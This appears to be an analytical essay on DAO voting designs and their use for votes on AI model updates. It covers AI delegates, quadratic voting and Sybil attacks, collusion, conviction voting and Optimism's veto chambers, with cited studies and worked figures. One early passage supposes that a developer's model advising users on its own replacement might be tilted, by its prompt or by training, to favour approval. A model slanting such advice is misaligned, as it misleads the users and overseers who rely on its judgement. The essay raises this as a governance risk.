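Agreement with the winning side is also a weak test of judgement, especially if large holders decide the result. The researchers also found that token prices rose after roughly half of the AI's choices, about as often as after the DAOs' actual decisions. The study used GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model far less capable than current ones, so a newer agent might do much better on contested proposals.

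Relying on only a few models can make a group's decisions worse, even when the models are more accurate than the voters. Suppose 60 of 101 voters follow the same model, which is right 80% of the time, and the other 41 vote independently and are right 60% of the time. The 60 always form a majority, so the group is right 80% of the time. If all 101 had voted independently with 60% accuracy, the group would have been right 98% of the time.

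This is the same problem as one human delegate holding too many votes, but it is harder to see because the voting record would show 60 separate accounts. A misleading test report that fooled the model would also fool everyone who followed it. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), finds that researchers have begun to study AI agents in blockchain governance but have no common framework for securing the agents' participation.

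Votes on model updates would add a conflict of interest. If users asked a developer's model whether to approve its replacement, the developer would control both the adviser and the proposal. It could change the system prompt to favour approval, or the model might have learned in training to judge the developer's plans too favourably. Users could consult a competitor's model instead, but the competitor might gain from delaying the update.

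Voting rules could require AI delegates to disclose which model they use and who supplies it, much as MakerDAO required its paid delegates to disclose conflicts of interest. They could also bar a developer's models from voting on that developer's updates. Neither rule would stop someone from asking the model privately and voting as it advised.

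## Can quadratic voting weaken large holders?

Under quadratic voting, each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last. A voter spends v² credits to cast v votes, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. In theory the rule works very well if every voter is a separate person acting alone. Most DAOs cannot check that, and a large holder can defeat the rule by opening more accounts. The stakeholders in this section are token holders, users of an AI model and donors on the funding platform Gitcoin.

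### Why the price is squared

Suppose winning is worth u to a voter, and one more vote has a chance p of deciding the result. That vote is worth p × u. Its cost is about 2v, the rate at which v² grows, so the voter should keep buying until the two are equal:

2v = p × u, which gives v = p × u / 2.

If everyone has the same chance of changing the outcome with one more vote, then under quadratic voting someone who cares ten times as much buys ten times as many votes, so the side with more at stake in total wins. Other pricing rules don't have this effect. If v votes cost v³, someone who cared 100 times as much would buy only ten times as many. At a flat price per vote, the person who cared most would keep buying after everyone else had stopped.

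The update discussed earlier would earn one business customer $10 million and cost ten million users $2 each. If the customer buys 1,000 votes for $1 million, each user should buy 0.0002 votes. Together the users would cast 2,000 votes and win by two to one, which is the right result because they have twice as much at stake.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, proved a theorem based on this reasoning. Their voters choose between two options and pay for votes with money that is worth the same to everyone. Each voter's stake is private and independent of the others', and nobody colludes. As the number of voters grows, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks toward zero as a share of the benefit at stake.

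The proof is harder than the simple argument because p is not quite the same for everyone. When one side is well ahead, a voter with an extreme view on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. In Lalley and Weyl's model, the chance that the group contains such a voter falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

The theory also assumes that everyone votes, but Kaplow and Kominers (2017) point out in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* that people have their own reasons for voting or abstaining. Each user in the example would gain a few millionths of a cent by voting. If fewer than half of them voted, the customer would win. Quadratic pricing therefore doesn't remove the advantage that Olson found in small groups.

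### Equal credits and square roots

A rich voter can buy more votes than a poor one who cares just as much. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses one solution, which is to give each person the same number of credits to spread over several decisions. With 100 credits, a user could cast ten votes on one model update or five on each of four. If there were only one update and nothing to save for, everyone would spend all their credits and the rule would become one person, one vote.

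*Collusion In Quadratic Voting* raises the concern that credits also make control of the agenda more valuable. A developer could put several alarming but minor updates to a vote first, so that its critics have few credits left for the important one.

In DAOs, "quadratic voting" often means that an account gets votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. The arithmetic is the same as in Lalley and Weyl's version, but voters don't spend their tokens, so their votes reflect how much they own rather than how much they care. Lalley and Weyl's theorem therefore doesn't apply.

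Giving every voter equal credits makes wealth irrelevant, but the organiser must first check that each voter is a real person. The square-root rule needs no list of people, which makes it attractive to DAOs, but it weakens large holders only if each keeps its holdings in one account.

### How a large holder gets round the rule

Suppose one holder has 10,000 tokens and 100 others have 100 each. With one vote per token, they tie at 10,000 votes each. Under the square-root rule the large holder has 100 votes, and the small holders have ten each, or 1,000 in total. The large holder can then carry out a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many voters:

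| Large holder's accounts | Tokens in each | Large holder's votes | Small holders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

In general, someone who divides W tokens equally among n accounts gets

n × √(W/n) = √(n × W) votes.

Small holders could split their tokens too. If everyone split their holdings into single tokens, the DAO would be back to one vote per token, with extra fees.

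Fees don't solve the problem. Suppose each account costs c tokens to set up and vote with. An account holding x tokens then yields √x votes for x + c tokens, and a holder gets the most votes per token by setting x equal to c. A holder with W tokens therefore gets W / (2√c) votes, which still doubles whenever W doubles. At a cost of one token per account, the large holder would have 5,000 votes and win easily. Forcing a tie would require a cost of 25 tokens per account, a quarter of what a small holder owns. Small holders would also pay part of that cost, since it includes the cost of voting.

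Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, proved that no rule based only on account balances escapes this. If an account of some size can vote, and each extra account costs a fixed amount, an attacker's power grows at least in proportion to their tokens. They then took the ten latest completed proposals from each of five DAOs and calculated what it would have cost to match everyone who voted:

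| DAO | One vote per token | Square-root rule with split accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| Ethereum Name Service | $9.7 million | $6,600 |

The attack becomes so cheap partly because a few large delegates cast most of the honest votes. Taking the square root of holdings greatly reduces their votes but hardly affects those of an attacker with thousands of tiny accounts. Rules that favour small accounts more strongly are even easier to exploit. If votes grew with the fourth root of holdings, an attacker could match Uniswap's voters for about $1,300.

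These figures assume that other holders don't respond. Many new accounts might prompt more opposition, but an attacker who needs $75,000 instead of $300 million can afford to outvote a good deal of it. Without identity checks, the square-root rule leaves a DAO less safe than ordinary token voting does.

### A proof that assumes fixed identities

*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. They prove that taking the square root of each holder's tokens lowers the Gini coefficient of voting power. They also state that it raises the Nakamoto coefficient, but they prove only that the coefficient never falls. For example, if one holder has 90 tokens and another has 10, the larger holder still gets 75% of the votes, so the coefficient stays at 1.

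Quadratic voting can weaken large holders substantially. In the invented DAO with delegates A to J, taking the square root of each delegate's votes cuts A's share from 42% to 24%. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.57 to 0.32 and the HHI from 0.245 to 0.137, while the Nakamoto coefficient rises from 2 to 3.

But the proof compares two ways of counting the holdings of a fixed list of voters, so it doesn't cover how A might react. Suppose A owns the tokens behind those 420 votes and spreads them evenly over 11 accounts. A then has √(11 × 420), or about 68 votes, against 65 for everyone else, which is a majority A did not have under the ordinary rule. Measuring concentration by account would give a Nakamoto coefficient of 8, when the true figure is 1.

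Kovalchuk and colleagues acknowledge that two forms of quadratic voting are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, but say that a third, which lets voters cast the full square root of their tokens as votes on every proposal, is not. Bennett and colleagues' theorem contradicts this, because a holder can still gain votes on each proposal by splitting tokens across accounts.

### Collusion and bribery

Even if every account belongs to a different person, people can work together to buy votes more cheaply. The business customer in the earlier example paid $1 million for 1,000 votes. If it had asked 1,000 employees to buy one vote each, the same number of votes would have cost $1,000. For $100,000, the employees could have bought ten votes each and beaten the users by five to one.

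*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) estimated how many colluders would be needed in an electorate the size of California's. If nobody suspected them, three to seven people with extreme views might be enough. If other voters expected collusion, they would buy more votes to counter it, and the group would need roughly a thousand members. Weyl thought the authorities would probably notice a group that large. These estimates rest on approximations rather than full proofs, and they concern votes bought with money. They also depend on voters knowing roughly how much collusion to expect, which they might not know in a vote on a technical update.

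Trading support also works with credits. Kovalchuk and colleagues give the example of three voters with three coins each, who each favour a different proposal. If each voter spends all three coins on their favourite, each proposal gets √3, or about 1.7, votes. If they agree to put one coin on every proposal, each proposal gets three votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculates that two voters gain a factor of √2 by trading support in a grants programme where voters could not open extra accounts.

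A briber can exploit the same pricing. A voter's first vote on an issue costs one credit, while the tenth costs 19, so the cheapest way to buy 1,000 votes is to buy one from each of 1,000 people. Someone with 100 credits might sell that one vote for very little, because they would still have 99 credits, enough for almost ten votes on something they cared about.

Secret ballots make bribery harder, but a comment in the online discussion *Quadratic voting and collusion* explains that voters must also be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to. Otherwise a buyer can demand proof before paying, and influence again depends on money. Most DAO votes are public, so a buyer can look them up.

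### What happened at Gitcoin

Legislatures have been the easiest test of the equal-credit version because everyone knows who the voters are. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives each received 100 credits to help rank more than 100 spending bills. The Inclusive.AI experiment compared quadratic votes with weighted votes on AI questions. Gitcoin is a harder test because anyone can open an account and there is money to win.

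Gitcoin funds open-source software and other public goods through a related rule, quadratic funding. Sponsors supply a pool of money, and small donations determine how it is divided. If donors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, its funding target is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

A hundred donors giving $1 each produce a target of $10,000, while one donor giving $100 produces a target of $100. The pool pays the difference between the target and the donations, scaled down if there isn't enough money. A donor can therefore gain a lot by posing as 100 people.

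Many people apparently tried to gain influence through multiple accounts in Gitcoin's fourteenth round, in 2022. Gitcoin's fraud team flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors as Sybils and stopped their donations from influencing the pool. But Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* estimates that only 22.1% of donors, or about 9,900, were Sybils. If that is right, the team wrongly flagged more than 6,000 people. To save money, it had recently cut human review from 12,000 accounts to 3,000. A vote on model updates with the same error rate would disenfranchise about one in six genuine voters.

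Removing fake accounts did not stop real people from coordinating. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes how two project owners can profit by backing each other. If each has $100 and gives $50 to each project, each project's funding target is (√50 + √50)², or $200. With an unlimited matching pool, both owners double their money.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports interviews with eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six said that the original rule favoured the most popular projects too heavily. The researchers had designed a replacement that groups donors by the projects they support and gives more money to a project whose support comes from different groups. Gitcoin's round managers used it, alone or blended with the old rule, in 32 of 38 rounds from late 2023. Weyl helped to invent both rules, so the paper's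 favourable verdict is partly his judgement of his own work, but the managers could have kept the old rule.

A round in October 2025 is further evidence for the new rule. Giveth (2025), the donation platform that ran it, found Sybil accounts that had passed the identity checks, but excluding them made no practical difference to the results. The test was fairly small, with 1,286 people giving $36,657 and sponsors adding $300,000, according to Luz's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*.

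The new rule is harder to understand, however. In the comments on Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), one participant asked why a project with 41 donors and $80 in donations had received $5,298 from the pool, while another with 79 donors and $250 had received $356. Gitcoin told others with similar questions that a wide range of donors mattered more than how many there were or how much they gave.

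The rule can also penalise honest agreement. One manager whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that donors who independently reached the same conclusions counted for less. In a vote on model updates, thousands of users who opposed the same series of unsafe changes might look like a coordinated bloc, and the rule would reduce their influence when their agreement was most informative.

### Who checks that voters are people?

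Proof of personhood means checking that each account belongs to a different human. Some systems scan part of the body. BrightID uses data on who knows whom, while Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, scores people on evidence such as their other online accounts and past transactions.

With such a check in place, the large holder in the earlier example could no longer open 100 accounts for almost nothing, but could still pay 100 real people for access to their accounts. A scan can show that someone exists and has not enrolled before, but not whether they still control the account or whether anyone has paid or threatened them. Bennett and colleagues conclude that personhood checks stop the attack only if verified accounts cost more to acquire than control of the vote is worth.

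Suppose 200,000 verified users vote on an update, and each spreads 100 credits evenly over four decisions. Each user casts five votes on the update, for a total of one million. A buyer could have each purchased account spend all its credits on this update, for ten votes, and would need only 100,000 accounts to match all the other voters combined. At $10 an account, that would cost $1 million. The competitor in the earlier example, which stood to make $20 million by delaying a rival's release, could easily afford it.

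Stricter checks make accounts harder to fake but shut out more real people. Gitcoin's fraud team imagined 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. If only 20 completed every check and another 20 completed some, a strict system would exclude the other 60, most of them genuine. Some people will also refuse to provide a body scan or personal details to vote on updates to a chatbot.

Whoever runs the identity checks decides who can vote. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) observes that Gitcoin gave up some decentralisation by putting a management team in charge of identity. The operator may also have a stake in the result. In Gitcoin's spring 2025 round, Human Passport helped to determine which donors counted and was itself among the top recipients, with about $20,000. There is no sign that it favoured its own donors, but election rules would normally prohibit such a conflict of interest.

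The conflict would be more serious with World, formerly Worldcoin, which photographs people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they have not enrolled before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded World. If OpenAI relied on World for votes on its model updates, World would control the list of people entitled to overrule him. It could tip a close vote by approving false accounts or suspending real ones, and users who lost would have reason to doubt the result even if World had done neither.

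Accepting a second, independent identity system would make voters less dependent on World, but people could then enrol in both and vote twice. To prevent this, the two operators would have to compare their records, which would weaken the privacy that many people would want before enrolling.

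## Does conviction voting reward commitment or wealth?

Conviction voting gives support more weight the longer it stays on a proposal. Unlike quadratic voting, it needs no identity checks, because a holder who splits tokens among many accounts gains nothing. It rewards commitment up to a point, but among people who wait equally long, votes are exactly proportional to tokens. The stakeholders in this section are token holders and, at the end, users of an AI model.

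### How conviction builds up

In the original rule, members of a community place tokens behind requests for money from a common fund. If x tokens support a request, its conviction on day t is

yₜ = α × yₜ₋₁ + x,

where α is a decay factor between 0 and 1. Starting from zero, this adds up to

yₜ = x × (1 + α + α² + … + αᵗ⁻¹) = x × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α).

As the days pass, αᵗ shrinks towards zero, so conviction approaches a limit of x / (1 − α).

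The half-life, h, is the time conviction takes to get halfway to that limit, or to fall by half once the supporters leave. Since αʰ must equal ½, a half-life of three days gives an α of about 0.794. After 15 days, support has 97% of its full weight, so someone who has backed a request for three years has hardly more influence than someone who has backed it for three weeks.

A request passes as soon as its conviction reaches a threshold, which rises with the share of the fund requested. Let z be that share, β the largest share anyone may request, S the number of tokens that can vote, and ρ a constant that the community chooses. A common formula for the threshold is

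y* = ρ × S / ((1 − α) × (β − z)²).

Setting this equal to the limit x / (1 − α) gives the smallest share of tokens that could ever pass the request:

x / S = ρ / (β − z)².

With β at 20% and ρ at 0.0025, a request for 1% of the fund needs the support of about 7% of tokens, a request for 5% needs 11%, and one for 10% needs 25%. A request for 15% would need every token. Support at exactly the minimum would never reach the threshold, but any support above the minimum eventually would.

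### Ten per cent early against fifteen per cent late

Suppose a holder of 10% of tokens backs one request from the start, and holders of 15% begin to back a rival request after six days. The half-life is three days. The table gives each side's conviction as a percentage of the maximum, which a request would reach if every token backed it indefinitely.

| Day | Early holder (10%) | Late holders (15%) | Leader |
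|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.00 | 0 | Early |
| 6 | 7.50 | 0 | Early |
| 7 | 8.02 | 3.09 | Early |
| 8 | 8.43 | 5.55 | Early |
| 9 | 8.75 | 7.50 | Early |
| 10 | 9.01 | 9.05 | Late |
| 12 | 9.38 | 11.25 | Late |
| 15 | 9.69 | 13.13 | Late |
| Limit | 10 | 15 | Late |

The early holder leads through day 9, and the late holders lead from day 10. Starting even earlier would hardly have helped. If a holder with share a has already waited for years, newcomers with a larger share b still overtake after

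h × log₂(b / (b − a)),

which is 4.75 days here. Newcomers with 40% of tokens would need only 30 hours. The richer the newcomers are, the less the early holder's patience is worth.

A request passes when its conviction reaches a threshold, though, whether or not it has the lead. If each side wants 3% of the fund, the threshold is 8.65, so the early holder's request passes on day 9 and the late holders' request passes on day 10. The basic rule doesn't let anyone vote against a request, so the late holders could not have stopped the first one, even though they have more tokens.

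Life Itself's *Conviction Voting* quotes Jeff Emmett of the Commons Stack, a group that helped develop the rule. He argues for it on the grounds that members with consistent preferences gain more influence. The example supports this, within limits. Han and colleagues go further in their 2025 review and present conviction voting as one response to conflicts between large and small holders. But the rule gives everyone the same multiplier for the same wait, so in the DAO with delegates A to J, A would still have 42% of the conviction if all ten waited equally long.

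### Polkadot's rule of the same name

Polkadot is a blockchain network whose token holders vote on spending and software upgrades. There, "conviction" means a promise to keep tokens locked up after the vote. Votes count in full at once, and their number is

votes = tokens × multiplier.

Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov* lists these multipliers:

| Lock | None | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days | 56 days | 112 days | 224 days |
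|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per token | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The multiplier rises by one each time the lock doubles. A 2023 notice, *Locking periods after Polkadot runtime 1,000,000*, called the seven-day base an error and announced a change to 28 days, which would have made the longest lock 896 days. SubWallet, a company that makes Polkadot software, still gives the shorter periods in its guide *Cast vote for a referendum*.

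Under this system, commitment can outweigh a large difference in wealth. Someone who locks 1,000 tokens for 224 days gets 6,000 votes, while 50 people who each vote with 1,000 unlocked tokens get 5,000 in total. But larger holders can lock their tokens too. If a holder of 10% chooses the maximum lock, a holder of 15% needs a 112-day lock to outvote them (15 × 5 = 75 to 10 × 6 = 60). If both choose the maximum, the larger holder wins by 90 to 60.

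Locking tokens is also easier for people who won't need the money soon. Locked tokens can still earn staking rewards, and one lock can cover votes on several proposals at once, so an investor who planned to hold for years gives up very little. Someone who may need the money for next month's rent has to either give up access to it or vote without a lock, which gives them a tenth of a vote per token.

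According to Polkadot's help pages, only the winners of a vote have to keep their tokens locked. This is sensible, since the winners should live with the decision they imposed. The rule is harsher for people who delegate, because their lock starts when they withdraw the delegation, even if their delegate lost every vote.

Polkadot has a separate check on small, committed groups. The multipliers affect approval, the balance between votes for and against, but not support, the share of all tokens that vote in favour or abstain. Locking tokens for longer therefore doesn't help anyone meet the turnout requirement. Polkadot's designers never meant to take power away from wealthy holders. Polkadot's announcement of the current system says that half of the total stake, with enough conviction, should be able to command the network.

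### What happened in use

1Hive, an online community that funds projects with a token called Honey, was the first to use the original rule with real money. Gitcoin's *Conviction Voting* (updated in February 2026) reports that 1Hive's software has a default half-life of 48 hours. 1Hive's members can challenge a proposal they think breaks the community's covenant, which partly makes up for being unable to vote against it.

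The clearest complaint from 1Hive is about neglect rather than capture. *Challenges and Solutions*, a community document, says that many Honey tokens went to inactive members for months and that nobody was monitoring the continuing payments. It gives no figures, but the complaint fits a known weakness of conviction voting, which is that support stays in place until someone moves it. *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) warns that people who change their minds may stick with their old choice because support for a new request starts from zero.

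There is little evidence on the original rule. Its users are small communities, and there are no good published figures on their turnout or on how concentrated their conviction is. There has been no famous theft, but that may only be because these communities had little worth stealing.

Polkadot's voting is much better documented. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova studied 952 of its referenda in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026). (Two of the three work for Parity Technologies, which develops Polkadot.) In the earlier half of the sample, excluding people who had delegated their votes, 159 accounts voted in the average referendum and 496 in the busiest. In roughly 17% of referenda, the official result differed from the choice of most accounts. Token holdings, long locks and delegated votes could each cause such a reversal, so the figure can't show whether commitment or wealth overruled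 the majority.

Wealth clearly decided one early referendum, on paying for a wallet app. One account supplied 5 million of the 7.25 million votes against, using a multiplier of just 1. Without that account's votes, supporters would have led by 4.1 million to 2.25 million. However, there is no evidence that the holder gained at the others' expense.

Gitcoin also mentions a reported tenfold rise in votes per referendum after Polkadot introduced its current system in 2023. Lock multipliers can't explain the rise, because the old system already had them. A more likely reason is that Polkadot began to run many referenda at once and let holders choose different delegates for different subjects.

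Bittensor, a network that pays people to supply AI services, uses conviction to decide who controls its subnets, the separate markets that make it up. Previously, owners could stop managing a subnet and still collect 18% of its newly issued tokens. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that under the new rule, the person with the most conviction can become the owner. Taostats' *Conviction* adds that a subnet must be at least a year old, and that the existing owner's locked tokens count in full immediately. Only challengers have to wait, so the rule does not test the owner's patience.

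The threshold proved difficult to set. A software upgrade in 2026 changed which tokens counted towards the total, which made takeovers cheaper on most subnets, sometimes much cheaper. According to Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026), a further upgrade in August raised the expected cost above its old level, partly by requiring a challenger to reach 18% with a single key. TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* reported in May that ownership transfers were not yet active, and there is little public evidence of how they have worked since. But the first upgrade shows that an accounting change can make control cheaper without anyone voting for that.

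### Which attacks it would stop

Either form would have stopped a flash-loan attack like the one on Beanstalk. Under the original rule, tokens borrowed for a few seconds build up almost no conviction. On Polkadot, a borrower would have to withdraw the vote to get the tokens back, which would remove the vote from the count.

A DAO can get this protection without conviction voting. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes recording balances at many moments before a vote and weighting them. With equal weights over 30 days of 12-second blocks, $1 billion of tokens held for one block would count as about $4,600. Holders could still sell their tokens, unlike under a Polkadot lock.

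Last-minute token purchases are harder to rule out. Newcomers with 40% of tokens would need only those 30 hours to overtake the holder of 10%, though *Hybrid-DAOs* calls conviction voting immune to such purchases. The delay gives others time to react, if they are watching. Polkadot's version allows a different kind of late attack. A proposal must stay above both thresholds for a set confirmation period, and if that period runs past the main deadline, one large vote against the proposal can defeat it immediately. Its supporters would then have to submit it again.

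The original rule would also have stopped the attacker at Bonk DAO, who held just over 1% of tokens, because under the settings above even a tiny request needs more than 6%. But an attacker with 12% could pass a request for 5% of the fund in 12 days, then file another. Ten such requests would take about four months and remove 40% of the fund, assuming no new money came in and nobody filed a successful challenge.

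Locks don't prevent vote buying either. At Curve, a large exchange, holders lock tokens for up to four years to get votes on which trading pools receive newly issued tokens. Another organisation, Convex, gathered many of these locked tokens and let holders of its own token direct the votes. *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (2023) found that results were strongly associated with payments to voters, which had reached $248 million through a single service, Votium. The buyers needed no long-term stake in Curve because they paid only for the votes. On Convex, 1,124 accounts voted on which pools should receive new tokens, compared with an average of 77 on other Curve proposals.

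### Could it work for model updates?

Conviction voting suits a continuing choice among spending requests, several of which can win. A model update needs a yes or no by a certain date, and a fix for a dangerous fault may have to go out within hours. If conviction had a three-day half-life and approval required half of the maximum, even an update with unanimous support would take three days to pass, and one with 80% support would take more than four.

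With a one-hour half-life, the unanimous update would pass in an hour, but the early holder's longest possible lead over the holders of 15% would fall from 4.75 days to 95 minutes. The delay that protects voters from a surprise vote also postpones the safety fix, so no half-life can solve both problems.

The communities that use the rule seem to have reached a similar view. 1Hive's *Decisions* describes separate yes-or-no votes for changes to its software and settings. The Token Engineering Commons, which also funds projects by conviction voting, uses a different system for technical decisions. A model update is much more like a software upgrade than a grant.

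Polkadot's form of conviction voting does give a yes or no, but the median referendum in the later half of Bhatt and colleagues' sample took 28 days. They propose ending a vote once the remaining voters are unlikely to change the result. Applied to past votes, their method would have decided the median referendum on day 11, and its result would have differed from the majority of accounts at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases. But the method counts accounts, so people would have a reason to open more if a DAO adopted it. For urgent changes, Polkadot's Technical Fellowship, a body of experts, can put a proposal on a faster track if a majority of its members agree. Token holders still vote on the proposal, but the experts decide whether it is urgent.

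The original rule would be more useful for setting a developer's standing priorities. Suppose the developer reserved 1,000 hours of staff time a month as the common fund, and users could support requests such as better answers in Welsh or fewer needless refusals. With the settings used earlier, a request for 50 hours would need lasting support from at least 11% of votes. Giving each user one vote instead of counting tokens would remove the advantage of wealth, but it would require the same identity checks as quadratic voting. Support could also expire after a set time, as MakerDAO's delegations did. The developer would still need another way to get approval for the resulting updates.

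## Do separate stakeholder chambers and vetoes resist capture better?

Dividing voters into separate chambers can make capture harder, but only if the chambers have different members and nobody can easily suspend them. In August 2025, Optimism, a blockchain network, gave four groups a veto over its software upgrades: token holders, users, apps and chains. The groups never blocked an upgrade, and within a year the foundation behind the network had suspended three of the four. This section also considers five groups with a stake in an AI developer.

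### What it costs to buy several chambers

Suppose four chambers vote on each update, and an attacker could buy control of the users' chamber for $1 million, the apps' for $2 million, the chains' for $4 million and the token holders' for $20 million. If k of the n chambers must approve an update, the attacker can force one through by buying the k cheapest chambers, or block one by buying the n − k + 1 cheapest.

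| Chambers that must approve | Cost of forcing an update through | Cost of blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | $1 million | $27 million |
| 2 of 4 | $3 million | $7 million |
| 3 of 4 | $7 million | $3 million |
| 4 of 4 | $27 million | $1 million |

If all four chambers must consent, forcing through a harmful update is very expensive, but a competitor who only wants to delay a release can do so for $1 million. If two are enough, an attacker can buy the users and the apps, so the high price of buying the token holders offers no protection. Requiring more chambers to consent makes updates harder to force through but easier to block, so the choice depends on whether a bad update or a blocked one would do more damage.

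The calculations also assume that each chamber has different members. Microsoft is both a part-owner of OpenAI and a major customer, so it could vote in two chambers. Anyone seeking to capture the process would gain a vote in both by winning over one such organization.

### How Optimism's veto worked

Like Arbitrum, Optimism runs on top of Ethereum, and other organisations use its software to run their own blockchains. According to *Governance in Season 8* (Cuesta Cañada, 2025), Optimism's voting system was meant to reduce platform risk, the danger that a platform changes against the interests of the people and businesses that depend on it. Anyone who builds a product on an AI model faces the same danger.

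| Group | Who qualified | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Token holders | Holders of OP, the network's token, or their delegates | One per token |
| Users | Up to 1,000 active users who passed a proof-of-personhood check | One each |
| Apps | At least 100 applications, ranked by the transaction fees they generated | One each |
| Chains | At least 15 chains, ranked by the revenue they contributed | One each |

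Users, apps and chains formed the Citizens' House, and token holders formed the Token House. Apps and chains voted as organisations because, in the previous season, some of their staff seemed to have voted in their own interest rather than their employer's.

Optimism's *Introducing improvements to the Protocol Upgrade process* describes a process in which an elected board of seven independent developers reviewed each upgrade, except for maintenance upgrades, before the four groups had one week to veto it. This is called optimistic approval: a proposal passes unless enough voters veto it within a set time, so busy people need to act only when something is wrong.

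Under Optimism Collective's *Operating Manual v1.0.1*, no group could veto alone, and the share of objectors required fell as more groups joined the veto. The table applies the manual's percentages to 1,000 users and to the smallest permitted numbers of apps and chains.

| Groups objecting | Share needed in each | Users | Apps | Chains | Share needed after a first veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
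| 2 | 17% | 170 | 17 | 3 | 23% |
| 3 | 14% | 140 | 14 | 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 11% | 110 | 11 | 2 | 17% |

After a veto and a week of discussion, the proposer could resubmit the upgrade, which then faced the higher thresholds in the last column. A third veto led to a three-week pause. The manual also requires a 30% quorum for all votes, although only objectors vote in a veto. A footnote suggests the veto percentages already allow for this.

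As few as 20 organisations, three chains and 17 apps, could have vetoed an upgrade. More worryingly, the same 20 acting together could have approved an upgrade that the board of elected experts had rejected. The groups could overrule the board at the same thresholds as a veto, and people who agreed with the board could not vote against the override.

Other decisions needed active support from both houses. Token holders had half the weight, and users, apps and chains had a sixth each. If T, U, A and C are the shares of each group's votes in favour, a proposal passed when

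T/2 + (U + A + C)/6 ≥ 0.6.

Token holders could not pass anything alone, since their unanimous support counted for only 0.5. But with the support of nine of the 15 chains, they would reach exactly 0.6, even if every user and app voted against. In January 2026, a plan to spend half of the network's revenue buying OP tokens needed a joint vote of this kind, according to The Defiant's *Optimism Voters Approve OP Buyback Plan Tied to Superchain Revenue*.

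### Six votes without a veto

Six upgrades went through the four-group process between September 2025 and spring 2026, and none came close to a veto. Agora, which runs the voting website, lists combined objections from 0.3% to 3.57%, but doesn't explain how it combines the groups. The Optimism Foundation's *Maintenance Upgrade* (2025), *Governor Upgrade Proposal* (2025) and *Upgrade 17* (2025) give separate figures for three of the votes.

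| Vote | Users objecting | Delegated tokens objecting | Apps | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade 16a, September 2025 | 6% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Governor upgrade, November 2025 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Upgrade 17, November 2025 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The 3.4% for Upgrade 17 was 34 users. This percentage does not measure turnout, because the record does not distinguish users who read the proposal and approved of it from those who never opened it.

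For the same reason, the lack of vetoes is almost no evidence of whether the system worked. The upgrades may all have been harmless, or the developers may have dropped anything likely to provoke a veto. Or nobody may have been paying attention, in which case a harmful upgrade would also have passed. This happened at Term Finance, where depositors had a veto but ignored it. Telling these cases apart would require a harmful proposal, a realistic drill, or evidence that developers changed an upgrade because they feared a veto.

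The largest stakeholders may have had a better way to get what they wanted. The Optimism Foundation says Upgrade 16a removed code from the previous upgrade "following partner feedback". If those partners ran chains or apps, they changed the software by talking to its developers. Ordinary users, the only members of the Citizens' House to object in any of the three votes, probably had no such access.

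Optimism used to pay more attention to the risk of capture. Its Anticapture Commission, a temporary body with 10 million delegated OP, was meant to strengthen the two-house system and guard the Token House. In July 2025 the commission recommended its own closure. It had seen no attempted capture in three seasons and had mostly done advocacy, which didn't require votes. Token holders were also about to stop voting actively on upgrades. They approved the closure by 53 million votes to about 9,500.

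Its reasoning has the same gap as the record of vetoes, because three quiet seasons could mean either that nobody wanted to capture the Token House or that 10 million guarded votes had deterred attackers. When the new system began, Optimism announced that it had also stopped paying delegates to vote. It therefore removed both a safeguard and a reason to pay attention just as it adopted a rule that treats silence as consent.

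### How three of the four groups lost their votes

In January 2026, the Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* called the developer board a critical part of the upgrade process and planned no change to it. Five months later, the Foundation's *Governance Update #12* paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. The Foundation said participation there was low and falling, perhaps because the groups had less to fear now that chains could increasingly decline an upgrade or run the software themselves.

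That argument has some force for a large chain, which can leave if it dislikes a decision. It is weaker for an ordinary user, and it would fail for most people who rely on a leading AI model. They can't keep running the old version after the developer retires it, because only the developer has the weights. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can keep the old version and so have less need of a vote.

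Only token holders could veto the next upgrade, in June. Voting on the matching changes to the manual and on a proposal to dissolve the developer board did not end until 15 July. Token holders approved both, each by more than 22 million votes to about 200,000. The Citizens' House had no vote on either because the Foundation had already paused it.

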